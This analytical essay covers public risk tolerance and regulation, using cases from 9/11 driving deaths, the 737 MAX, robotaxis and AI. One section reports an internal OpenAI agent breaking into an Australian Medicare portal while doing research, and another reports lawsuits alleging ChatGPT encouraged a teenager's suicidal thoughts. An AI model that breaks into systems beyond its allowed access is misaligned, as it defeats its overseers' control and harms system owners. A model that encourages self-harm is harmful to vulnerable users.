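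Gigerenzer tested the prediction in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), using data for the three months after the attacks. Myers reports in *It's the Mundane Stuff That Kills* that about 350 more people died on the roads in the last three months of 2001 than the average for those months in the previous five years, which is more than the number who died on the four planes. Gigerenzer later extended the count to a full year, during which interstate highway travel increased, and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

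Gigerenzer's estimate of 1,500 extra road deaths in a year from fear of flying depends heavily on the baseline. About 42,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, so 1,500 more is a rise of less than 4%. In federal records the total rose to about 43,000 in 2002, but it was still about that high in 2004, when air travel had recovered. Growing traffic may therefore explain some of the deaths he attributed to fear.

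A critique, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, raised a different problem. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. National totals cannot show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, partly answered this by comparing regions. They found that regional differences in the increase in driving best explained where deaths rose. Driving increased most where people had plenty of highways and cars and, to a lesser extent, near New York. But regional figures are still figures for groups. Jenny Su and colleagues had also suggested in 2009 that stress made people near the attacks drive worse, which would produce a regional pattern too.

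Travellers avoided airports because of new security checks as well as fear. The checks made short flights slower and more annoying, and Garrick Blalock and colleagues estimated that baggage screening alone cut passenger numbers by about 6%. Some of the extra driving was therefore a response to the government's security measures after the attacks.

Avoiding one danger doesn't always expose people to a worse one. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no increase in fatal road accidents. Perhaps fewer Spaniards than Americans switched to driving. That would fit the finding that the increase in American driving after the September 11 attacks depended more on the opportunity to drive than on closeness to the attacks.

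Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that a disaster on the scale of September 11 would have had to happen about once a month for flying to be as risky as driving on rural interstates. Nobody could rule that out in the first weeks, so it was defensible for Americans to cancel flights that September. By the following spring there had been no further attack, and the case for driving long distances to stay safe had become very weak.

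### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain steep manoeuvres. To compensate, it added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off in normal flight. If the pilots pulled the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again a few seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

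In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA's emergency directive told pilots what to do if the nose kept dropping, but it did not mention MCAS. Boeing started work on a software fix while airlines kept flying the planes. In December, an FAA risk analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software.

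The second crash was on March 10, 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the plane the next day, and most other countries followed within two days. The FAA was among the last to act, on March 13. The MAX did not carry American passengers again until the end of December 2020. By then, Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once per event. The FAA also required pilots to train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

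The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes implied that a second crash was unlikely to come soon, even though the total sounds like an obvious reason to ground the fleet. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 planes. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 plane-years. The fleet flew very roughly 110 plane-years between the two crashes, so the FAA's estimate gives about a 1% chance of a crash in that period.

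The plane's own record suggested a much higher risk. The MAX had flown about 150 plane-years before the Lion Air crash, and at that rate the chance of another crash in the next 110 plane-years was about one in two. One crash is not enough evidence for a rate that high, since earlier 737s had flown safely for decades, so a reasonable estimate would have fallen between this one and the FAA's. But the FAA had good reason to distrust its own figure, because it had assumed that almost all crews would react correctly to a failure that the Lion Air crew had been unable to handle.

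Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The FAA did not have this warning. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, called the decision to keep flying a gamble with the public's safety. *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that the committee's Democratic majority blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

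The FAA's response to the first 737 MAX crash was too weak, even without hindsight. It could have done more than send out a reminder without grounding every plane, by naming MCAS in its directive and requiring simulator training straight away. The worldwide grounding is much easier to defend, because by then the MAX had crashed twice in about 260 plane-years, on similar flight paths.

Passengers' behavior after the plane returned is harder to measure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from December 2020, more than half of American adults said they would be unlikely to fly on a MAX. The pandemic was disrupting all air travel at the time, so total ticket sales don't show how many people followed through. Many passengers also never check which plane they have booked, and those who do may find that the only convenient flight is on a MAX. Airlines kept ordering the plane, which suggests they did not expect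 large numbers of people to refuse to board.

Older evidence suggests that passengers who avoid a type of plane after a crash soon go back to it. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, Arnold Barnett and colleagues studied travel agents' bookings on routes where DC-10s competed with other jets. Travellers avoided the DC-10 at first, but the avoidance had mostly ended within about two months.

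The FAA's tolerance changed for longer. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 planes for about three weeks. The travel site Kayak reported that use of its filter for excluding the MAX rose fifteenfold, but probably only a small minority of travellers use such a filter, and searches don't show what people booked.

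### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine. But it never identified her as a pedestrian, because the software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept changing how it classified her, and each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into its path.

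Uber had also weakened the car's emergency braking. Its software waited a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that its braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. That left the safety operator to intervene, but she was watching a television show on her phone, according to AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

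In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors. Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. The car had completed the same test route 72 times, so he argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable and that the term "complacency" blames the operator's state of mind. Laboratory evidence on steady automation supports his general point about vigilance. It is less persuasive as an excuse for watching television, though Uber could have noticed this by checking its own cameras.

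Arizona's governor, who had invited Uber to the state with few conditions, suspended its testing eight days after the crash. Uber stopped testing everywhere and returned to public roads nine months later, in Pittsburgh, on a much smaller scale. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Other companies slowed their plans too, but Arizona let them continue, and Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

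Suspending Uber was reasonable given what the state knew. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles, and human drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A car as safe as the average human driver would have had only about a 4% chance of a fatal crash by then. That alone does not prove that the cars were dangerous, but pausing a test program for a few weeks while investigators examined it did the public very little harm.

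Arizona's response looks too weak for self-driving cars as a whole, because any company that relied on one bored person to watch a mostly reliable machine faced the same problem as Uber. The NTSB also criticised the state's lack of oversight and recommended that it require companies to submit, before testing, a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators.

### Cruise in San Francisco

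The Cruise crash should be considered separately from the account of it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled, KQED reported. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

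Many human drivers would also have hit the woman, since another car had just thrown her into the road, but few would then have driven on and dragged her, as the Cruise car did. The dragging was the new information about the technology, and regulators did not hear about it when they met Cruise's staff the next day. The staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but the connection was poor and nobody mentioned it aloud. This account comes from a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to Cruise's summary, the review blamed a failure of leadership and found that the evidence did not establish that staff meant to deceive regulators.

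California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of the dragging from another government agency and did not receive the full footage until October 13, according to its suspension order, on file with the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2023). On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, with "no set time" for their return (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

 

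Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country to "earn public trust", Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine other leaders and about a quarter of its staff. It never carried paying passengers without a driver again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and the growing competition.

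The California DMV learned about the dragging and that Cruise had not disclosed it at the same time, so the timing of the suspension does not show how much the concealment mattered. The DMV's order cited both the cars' behavior and the withheld information as grounds. The later fines are clearer evidence because all three concerned what Cruise had failed to report. Cruise paid $112,500 to the state utilities commission, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and $500,000 in a settlement with federal prosecutors.

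Judged against the injury, losing a whole business looks like a very heavy penalty. But a penalty for concealment has to do a different job, which is to make honesty the better choice for the next company. A company that cares only about money will be honest if

penalty > gain from concealment / chance of getting caught

If hiding a fault saves a company $10 million and the chance of getting caught is one in five, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter the company. Cruise's fines totalled about $2.1 million and would deter very little by themselves, so the deterrent was the suspension. Regulators also get nearly all their information about driverless cars from companies, so once they doubted Cruise's account of one crash, they had reason to doubt its whole safety record.

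Few people will have read the review. The engineer Dan Luu read five news stories about it, then skimmed the review, and concluded that the writers of four of the stories probably had not read it. Such coverage is the kind of reinterpretation that Kasperson and colleagues describe, and it may have made it harder for the public to distinguish what the car did from what the company left out.

### Waymo and school buses

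Waymo's school-bus violations have led to official action even though no injuries have been reported. In the autumn of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus that had its stop arm out. Schools counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The cars slowed or stopped, then drove past. Waymo finished updating the software on November 17 and filed a formal recall for 3,067 vehicles in December (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). A software recall like this does not take cars off the road. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the streets while buses were running, and the company declined.

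In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

Waymo's update may have worked even though most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after it. Waymo was expanding fast, and the period after the update may have been longer than the period before. Suppose its cars met four times as many school buses after the update as before. Even if the update had halved the rate of violations, two-thirds of them would have come afterwards. To settle this, NHTSA would need to publish the number of incidents and the miles driven in each period, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After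 the* (2026) points out that the total count is hidden.

Waymo's filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That should reassure regulators only slightly. Stop arms protect children who may run across the road, and a car can pass many stopped buses without hitting anyone before a child runs out. Treating those passes as proof of safety would repeat NASA's mistake with the damaged seals. But withdrawing the cars would put some of their passengers into human-driven cars, which have more injury crashes. A ban on driving near schools at bus times would have moved far fewer passengers, and compared with that, the response in 2025 looks somewhat weak.

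In a separate incident in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation within days, but Waymo's ridership kept growing.

### Teenagers and companion chatbots

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional people. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. More families sued both companies that autumn.

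The companies changed their products within weeks of the new lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in November. Character.AI agreed to settle several of the families' cases in January 2026.

Lawmakers moved almost as fast. In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots, which people use for something like friendship. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell users they are talking to software if they might think otherwise, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. Families can sue for violations. New York had adopted similar but narrower rules that spring. The requirements have no end date, so they will stay in force even if public attention fades.

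Nobody knew how many deaths chatbots had caused or prevented. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them might have felt the same without ChatGPT, and some may have got help because of it. The lawsuits showed that a chatbot could respond very badly in a long conversation, but not how often this happened.

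When so little is known, it makes sense to start with rules that impose little burden, in case the danger turns out to be small. Examples are referring suicidal users to a crisis line and showing a reminder every three hours, though there is little reason to think a reminder would stop someone in a crisis. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the operator could show they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he thought it might end up banning minors from using chatbots at all. Character.AI's own restriction went nearly that far, and it also took the service away from teenagers who enjoyed it safely. The company was in a better position than anyone else to collect the figures needed to judge whether that was an overreaction.

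### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It got the portal's server to run its commands without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. The table shows how the response unfolded, based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and later announcements.

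| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Government staff notice the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
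| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discusses it publicly |
| November 10 | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) argued at the time that the rhetoric went further than the facts, because the portal existed to publish statistics and nobody had corroborated Albanese's claim that the agent had written files to the server. OpenAI's email, which became public later, confirms that the agent wrote at least one file. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

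The planned regulator would be able to penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. A parliamentary committee went further and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and said it would support mandatory reporting. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from an official review, but these set no reporting rule or start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). It is unclear whether the agent broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

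PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, places the significance of the breach less in its immediate effects than in what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. This closely matches the definition of signal value. It also explains how the breach could justify a new regulator, which would be an excessive response to the leaked statistics and file names alone. The inference was sound because an agent had got past a government's defences during routine research, its developer took weeks to notice and another four weeks to report it by email, and both OpenAI and Anthropic soon disclosed comparable incidents in other countries.

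The breach also exposed weaknesses in the government, since the warning took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. Parliament had set up its committee in August, before the government knew about the breach, and Australia was already working on national AI standards. The breach was therefore not the sole cause of the policy, but it probably made the rules stricter and brought them forward. It is too early to know how much of the plan will survive until the government introduces legislation, which it intends to do in 2027.

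### Fear, punishment and caution

The responses that people call overreactions had different purposes, so we can't judge them all by the same benchmark. Americans who drove long distances in 2002 were trying to stay safe, so we can fairly compare the risk they avoided with the one they took. By that test, many of them chose badly. California penalized Cruise partly for withholding information, so the penalty shouldn't be judged only against one pedestrian's injuries. It would have been excessive if a smaller penalty could have made companies just as honest.

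Caution before the facts are known is also different from a refusal to learn. Regulators who grounded the MAX in March 2019 did not yet know what had gone wrong, and neither did Arizona's governor when he suspended Uber's self-driving tests. A pause can be right even if the technology later turns out to be safe, but it matters whether the pause ends, or the rule changes, once the facts are known. A refusal to learn would show up as a suspension that no evidence could lift.

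A single response can have several motives. Cruise's suspension was both a punishment and a precaution, and Australia's plans mix the two with a little political anger. Polls cannot separate these motives, because someone who fears robotaxis and someone who is furious with one company may both tell AAA that they would not ride in a self-driving car.

These cases also give a distorted picture of how people usually respond, because most of them are famous partly for the response. If regulators reacted strongly to one serious accident in 20, and a strong reaction made an accident ten times as likely to become well known, about a third of the well-known cases would involve a strong reaction, nearly seven times the true share. The Lion Air crash drew a weak response, but far fewer people would know about that response if a second plane had not crashed. To find out how often governments overreact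 or underreact, researchers would have to choose accidents by a rule that ignores the aftermath, such as every robotaxi crash with a serious injury, and then record what each regulator did.

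## Arguments for thresholds that follow public judgment and for thresholds fixed against it

A risk threshold that moves with public tolerance makes the public's mistakes part of the rules, but a regulator who fixes the threshold in advance may overrule the people who bear the risk. The disagreement is partly about how often the public is wrong and partly about who has the right to decide.

### A say for the people at risk

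The simplest argument for letting thresholds follow public judgment is that people who bear a risk should help decide how large it may be. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, gives a strict version in which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it could approve a landfill that saves a region money but makes the neighbors ill, even if nobody compensates them. Under Fischhoff's rule, the landfill would be acceptable only if its benefits outweighed its risks for the neighbors too.

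Fischhoff would base the rules on what people with reasonable attitudes to risk want after careful thought, rather than have regulators ask everyone about everything. Nobody has time to form a considered view of each technology, and people who knew that a project needed their consent could demand far more than they would normally think fair. Opinion polls mostly record quick answers, so a limit that moved with them would not meet his standard of careful thought.

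Most Americans want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, but a right to a say doesn't settle how often a limit should change, since a community could vote for a limit and keep it for five years. For the most advanced AI systems, the public has little say in setting limits, whether they are fixed or often revised. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger safety measures. Some researchers have proposed that the public help set these thresholds. But when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed one developer, it found no evidence that the company had asked the public how much risk people would accept.

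### Values that death counts leave out

Public judgments may also include things that statistics omit. Slovic argued in his 1987 article that lay people know less than experts about death rates but have a richer idea of risk, which includes whether exposure is voluntary and fair.

British railways are a good test of this argument, because their safety spending looks wasteful if only deaths count. Wolff reports in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* that about six passengers a year were dying in train accidents, compared with about 3,500 people on the roads. The railways had spent about £585 million on equipment to reduce collisions after trains pass red lights, at a cost of £5 million to £20 million per life saved. British safety regulators normally valued preventing a death at just over £1 million. The same money could probably have saved many more lives on the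 roads.

Wolff replies that the spending is irrational only if saving lives is the sole aim. He compares a derailment caused by faulty track with one caused by a car that bursts a tyre and skids onto the line. The two could be equally likely and kill the same number of people, but people would blame the railway much more for the faulty track. A society might reasonably pay more to prevent deaths that result from negligence or malice, as it seems to when it pays to catch murderers. By the same reasoning, regulators could treat Uber's crash in Tempe as worse than an unforeseeable failure that killed one person, because Uber had weakened the car's emergency braking. Wolff takes no final view on whether blame should influence safety rules.

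Legal scholars have argued over whether public fears express values. In a 2005 book, Cass Sunstein argued that people exaggerate many risks, and that experts protected from political pressure should weigh costs and benefits instead. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues answered in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that people's fears reflect their ideas of a good society, so experts who overrule the fears also overrule those ideas. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that people fear things that are not dangerous and neglect things that are, and he attributed both errors to the limits of human reasoning. Kahan and Slovic maintained in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views on those grounds.

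Both sides are probably right about some people. Suppose two people want self-driving cars to be five times as safe as human drivers. One doubts the companies' figures and would accept a smaller safety margin after an independent audit. The other thinks it is wrong for a company to profit from a machine that kills people, and would not change her mind after an audit. Only the second demand is mainly about values. The first seems common, judging by what Liu and colleagues found about trust. To find out how much of a demand would remain once people were better informed, regulators would have to inform a sample of people and ask them again.

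People's values also conflict, so no single limit can reflect them all. Kahan and colleagues concede that the best defense of Sunstein's plan may be that it keeps safety rules out of divisive fights over what kind of society to have.

### What people learn from use

Thresholds that follow public judgment can also reflect experience. Before robotaxis existed, people could not know whether they would enjoy riding without a driver or how the cars would behave around cyclists. A limit fixed in 2016 would have relied on the guesses of people who had never used a robotaxi.

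But everyday experience with a technology mainly teaches people about its benefits and frequent problems. That is a good reason to revise an estimate of how useful the technology is, but it doesn't justify relaxing a limit on rare disasters.

### Scares and neglect

Supporters of fixed thresholds argue that a government that follows public opinion will spend too much on some risks and too little on others. Stephen Breyer, a future US Supreme Court justice, made this case in a 1993 book that Zubler (1994) reviewed in *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. One rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while one on hazardous waste cost about $4.2 billion. A sewage rule meant to save one life every five years would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, because it encouraged operators to burn the waste.

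Breyer described a vicious circle in which the public misjudges a risk, Congress overreacts, and the resulting rules work badly, which makes people more cynical and more alarmed. He thought scientific uncertainty made this worse because it can make any rule look arbitrary. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, shielded from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how mistaken beliefs can spread through a whole society. In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they then repeat it to others. Some repeat it because they assume others know more, and some hide their doubts to avoid disapproval.

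A standard example from economics shows how little evidence can start a cascade. Suppose each person has some private information about whether a chatbot is dangerous, and this information is right two times in three. If the first two people to speak both call it dangerous, a third person whose own information suggests it is safe should still agree with them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The same is true of everyone who speaks later. If the chatbot is safe, the first two speakers will both be wrong one time in nine, and everyone after them will be wrong too. A poll would then find a thousand people worried on the basis of information from only two, and a limit that tracked the poll would give that information far too much weight.

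Kuran and Sunstein mostly discuss scares, but the same process could spread false reassurance. An employee who sees colleagues paste confidential files into a chatbot may assume that someone has checked that it is safe.

Companies can also manipulate what people fear. *Reforming Risk Regulation* (Noll, 1996) describes how investors in direct-current electricity falsely convinced several American states in the 19th century that alternating current was more hazardous, which delayed a better technology for years. A company can also reduce fear of a risky feature by adding it gradually and waiting until customers depend on it. Under a threshold that follows public judgment, the company gets a looser limit by getting people used to the risk. A fixed limit removes that incentive, though companies can still lobby over where to set it.

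### Objections to insulated experts

Protecting regulators from public pressure would also make them less responsive to useful public alarm. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the campaigns that set off cascades often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. After families sued over teenagers' deaths, chatbot companies added protections within weeks. An expert committee working through a list of priorities could easily have taken longer.

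Experts have biases too. Viscusi and Gayer give examples in which behavioral and political biases affected government policy. Breyer's own examples include regulators who pursued their particular task so zealously that they lost sight of the cost. One waste site in New Hampshire received an extra $9.3 million of cleaning to protect children who might eat the dirt, although there were no children at the site.

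Another objection is that Breyer's plan is undemocratic. At Breyer's confirmation hearings, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had argued in the book that a single group with published criteria would give Congress and the public fewer and clearer choices to examine. That is a reasonable answer if the group publishes its criteria and Congress can overrule the group.

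Noll is more doubtful that such a system could survive, because elected officials care most about responding to voters. In the early years of American nuclear power, environmentalists and electricity customers had no right to take part in licensing decisions, and no license was significantly delayed. Once the environmental movement became powerful, Congress required regulators to hear environmentalists. In Noll's account, licensing then became so slow and strict that nuclear power was no longer commercially viable. High construction costs and other problems also hurt the industry, so the example is not conclusive. But it suggests that a limit set without the public may last only until the public has enough political power to overturn it.

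### Preferences that adapt to exposure

An adaptive preference forms when people adjust what they want, without noticing, to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea well known in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Someone who cannot remove the robotaxis around her may stop minding them in the same way. If so, her tolerance is weak evidence of consent, because it came from exposure she never agreed to. The argument is less persuasive for passengers, who can take another taxi.

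Choosing something repeatedly does not prove consent either. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that what people choose to see online partly reflects what they saw before. A chatbot's earlier replies may likewise shape what a user asks for next. Fischhoff adds that people who ignore a risk have not necessarily accepted it. He would ask them whether they had thought about it, had understood it and would make the same decision again.

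The problem with this argument is that it would let a regulator dismiss almost every opinion, because exposure shapes nearly all of them. People who came to like seat belts after the law required them had adapted too, and so has someone who fears robotaxis after years of alarming news.

Elster suggested distinguishing adaptation from learning by seeing what happens when people's options change. A preference based on learning should last, while an adapted one should reverse. A city could apply this by giving residents the crash record and a binding vote on whether the robotaxis stay. If people who had put up with the cars voted to remove them, their earlier tolerance was probably resignation. If they voted to keep them, regulators would have much better evidence of consent than a poll showing that complaints had stopped.

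### Judgments made too early

A fixed threshold also reflects someone's judgment at one moment, often made with little knowledge of the risk. Noll describes a dilemma for officials, who can regulate before they know how serious a risk is, which may be wasteful, or wait until they know, which may be disastrous. If they act early and fix the limit, their early guesses stay in force after better information arrives.

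Fischhoff objects particularly to fixing one level of risk for every technology. People sensibly accept more danger from something that benefits them more, and he thinks no reasonable person would want to live by a single rigid level. Setting a separate limit for each technology avoids this problem, but regulators must then judge how much risk each technology's benefits justify.

Some limits that look fixed can also drift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many AI developers now assess marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline, and that they choose different baselines. Suppose a company uses the riskiest model on the market as its baseline and allows a new model to be up to 10% riskier. If competitors follow the same rule, five successive releases could raise the risk by 61% without anyone breaking the rule. This limit would loosen much like a threshold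 that follows public judgment, except that it would follow competitors' models.

### Lives lost by waiting

A limit fixed against public judgment can be looser than people want. Few Americans in Shariff and colleagues' survey would ride in a self-driving car only 10% safer than the average driver. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND estimated how many lives could be lost by keeping such cars off the road until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios for the United States.

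| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives over the long term in all of them, and in most it also saved more in the near term. One reason is that the software improves as the cars cover more miles.

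These figures depend on how quickly the model's users assume the cars will spread and improve, and RAND states that the model predicts neither. Most of the difference in the table must come from the later decades, because slightly safer cars save few lives while they are rare. If cars that were 10% safer drove 5% of all miles in a year with 37,000 road deaths, they would prevent about 185 of them. The larger benefit comes from having nearly perfect cars in wide use sooner. A strict limit would therefore cause far fewer extra deaths if it delayed the cars by three years instead of 20, or if companies could improve them just as fast through supervised tests.

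RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

The main reply is that early crashes could turn the public against the cars. Kalra accepts this, and says that a severe backlash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. She thinks the right standard is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

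The two scenarios give a rough estimate of how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to save more lives. Suppose that early introduction saves 1.1 million lives unless a backlash stops the cars completely, in which case it saves none, and that late introduction carries no such risk. Early introduction would still save more lives on average if the chance of a backlash were below 47%. If a backlash only delayed the cars until 2040, early introduction would still save about as many lives as waiting. So far, strong reactions have mostly hurt single companies. Arizona suspended Uber's tests but let its competitors continue, and Waymo kept expanding after Cruise was suspended. But a backlash can also hurt a whole industry, as happened with nuclear power.

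Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that the public's double standard for machines and humans is already causing deaths. His main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treated the dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and when the staff could not keep up, some cars stopped in the road. Videos of them spread widely, although the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections and nobody was hurt. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, and most of those deaths get little attention.

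Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, is right that the attention an incident gets is a poor guide to the harm it does. But the power cut was informative, because many cars in one fleet stopped at the same time for the same reason, and in a worse emergency they could block ambulances. It is unclear how much public distrust is slowing Waymo, whose weekly rides doubled in a year. Slotkin cites company figures showing that Waymo's cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Cars with that record would meet even a strict limit, so the choice of limit matters more for companies with worse records.

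Counting lives can also hide who bears the risk. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites an argument by the philosopher Patrick Lin that fewer deaths overall might still be unacceptable if more cyclists died. Suppose self-driving cars cut deaths among people in cars from 1,000 to 600 but raised deaths among cyclists from 100 to 150. They would save a net 350 lives but fail Fischhoff's test unless the cyclists gained a benefit that outweighed the extra danger. Waymo does not seem to face this problem, since its figures show 84% fewer crashes with cyclists.

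### One accident under three rules

In an invented example, a city caps the number of robotaxis on its streets. Public tolerance, measured as the fleet size residents would accept, is 1.0 in the first year and in all earlier years. It then rises by 10% a year for five years without a serious accident, to 1.61, and halves to 0.81 after one occurs. The table compares a cap that follows current tolerance, a cap that follows average tolerance over the latest six years, and a fixed cap.

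| Type of cap | First year | Just before the accident | Just after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows current tolerance | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Follows the six-year average | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cap that follows current tolerance is loosest just before the accident, when a hidden fault would affect the most cars. Over the six years up to the accident, it allows 29% more cars in total than the fixed cap. The tightening afterwards does not make up for this. If tolerance started rising by 10% a year again, the cap would exceed 1.0 again within three years.

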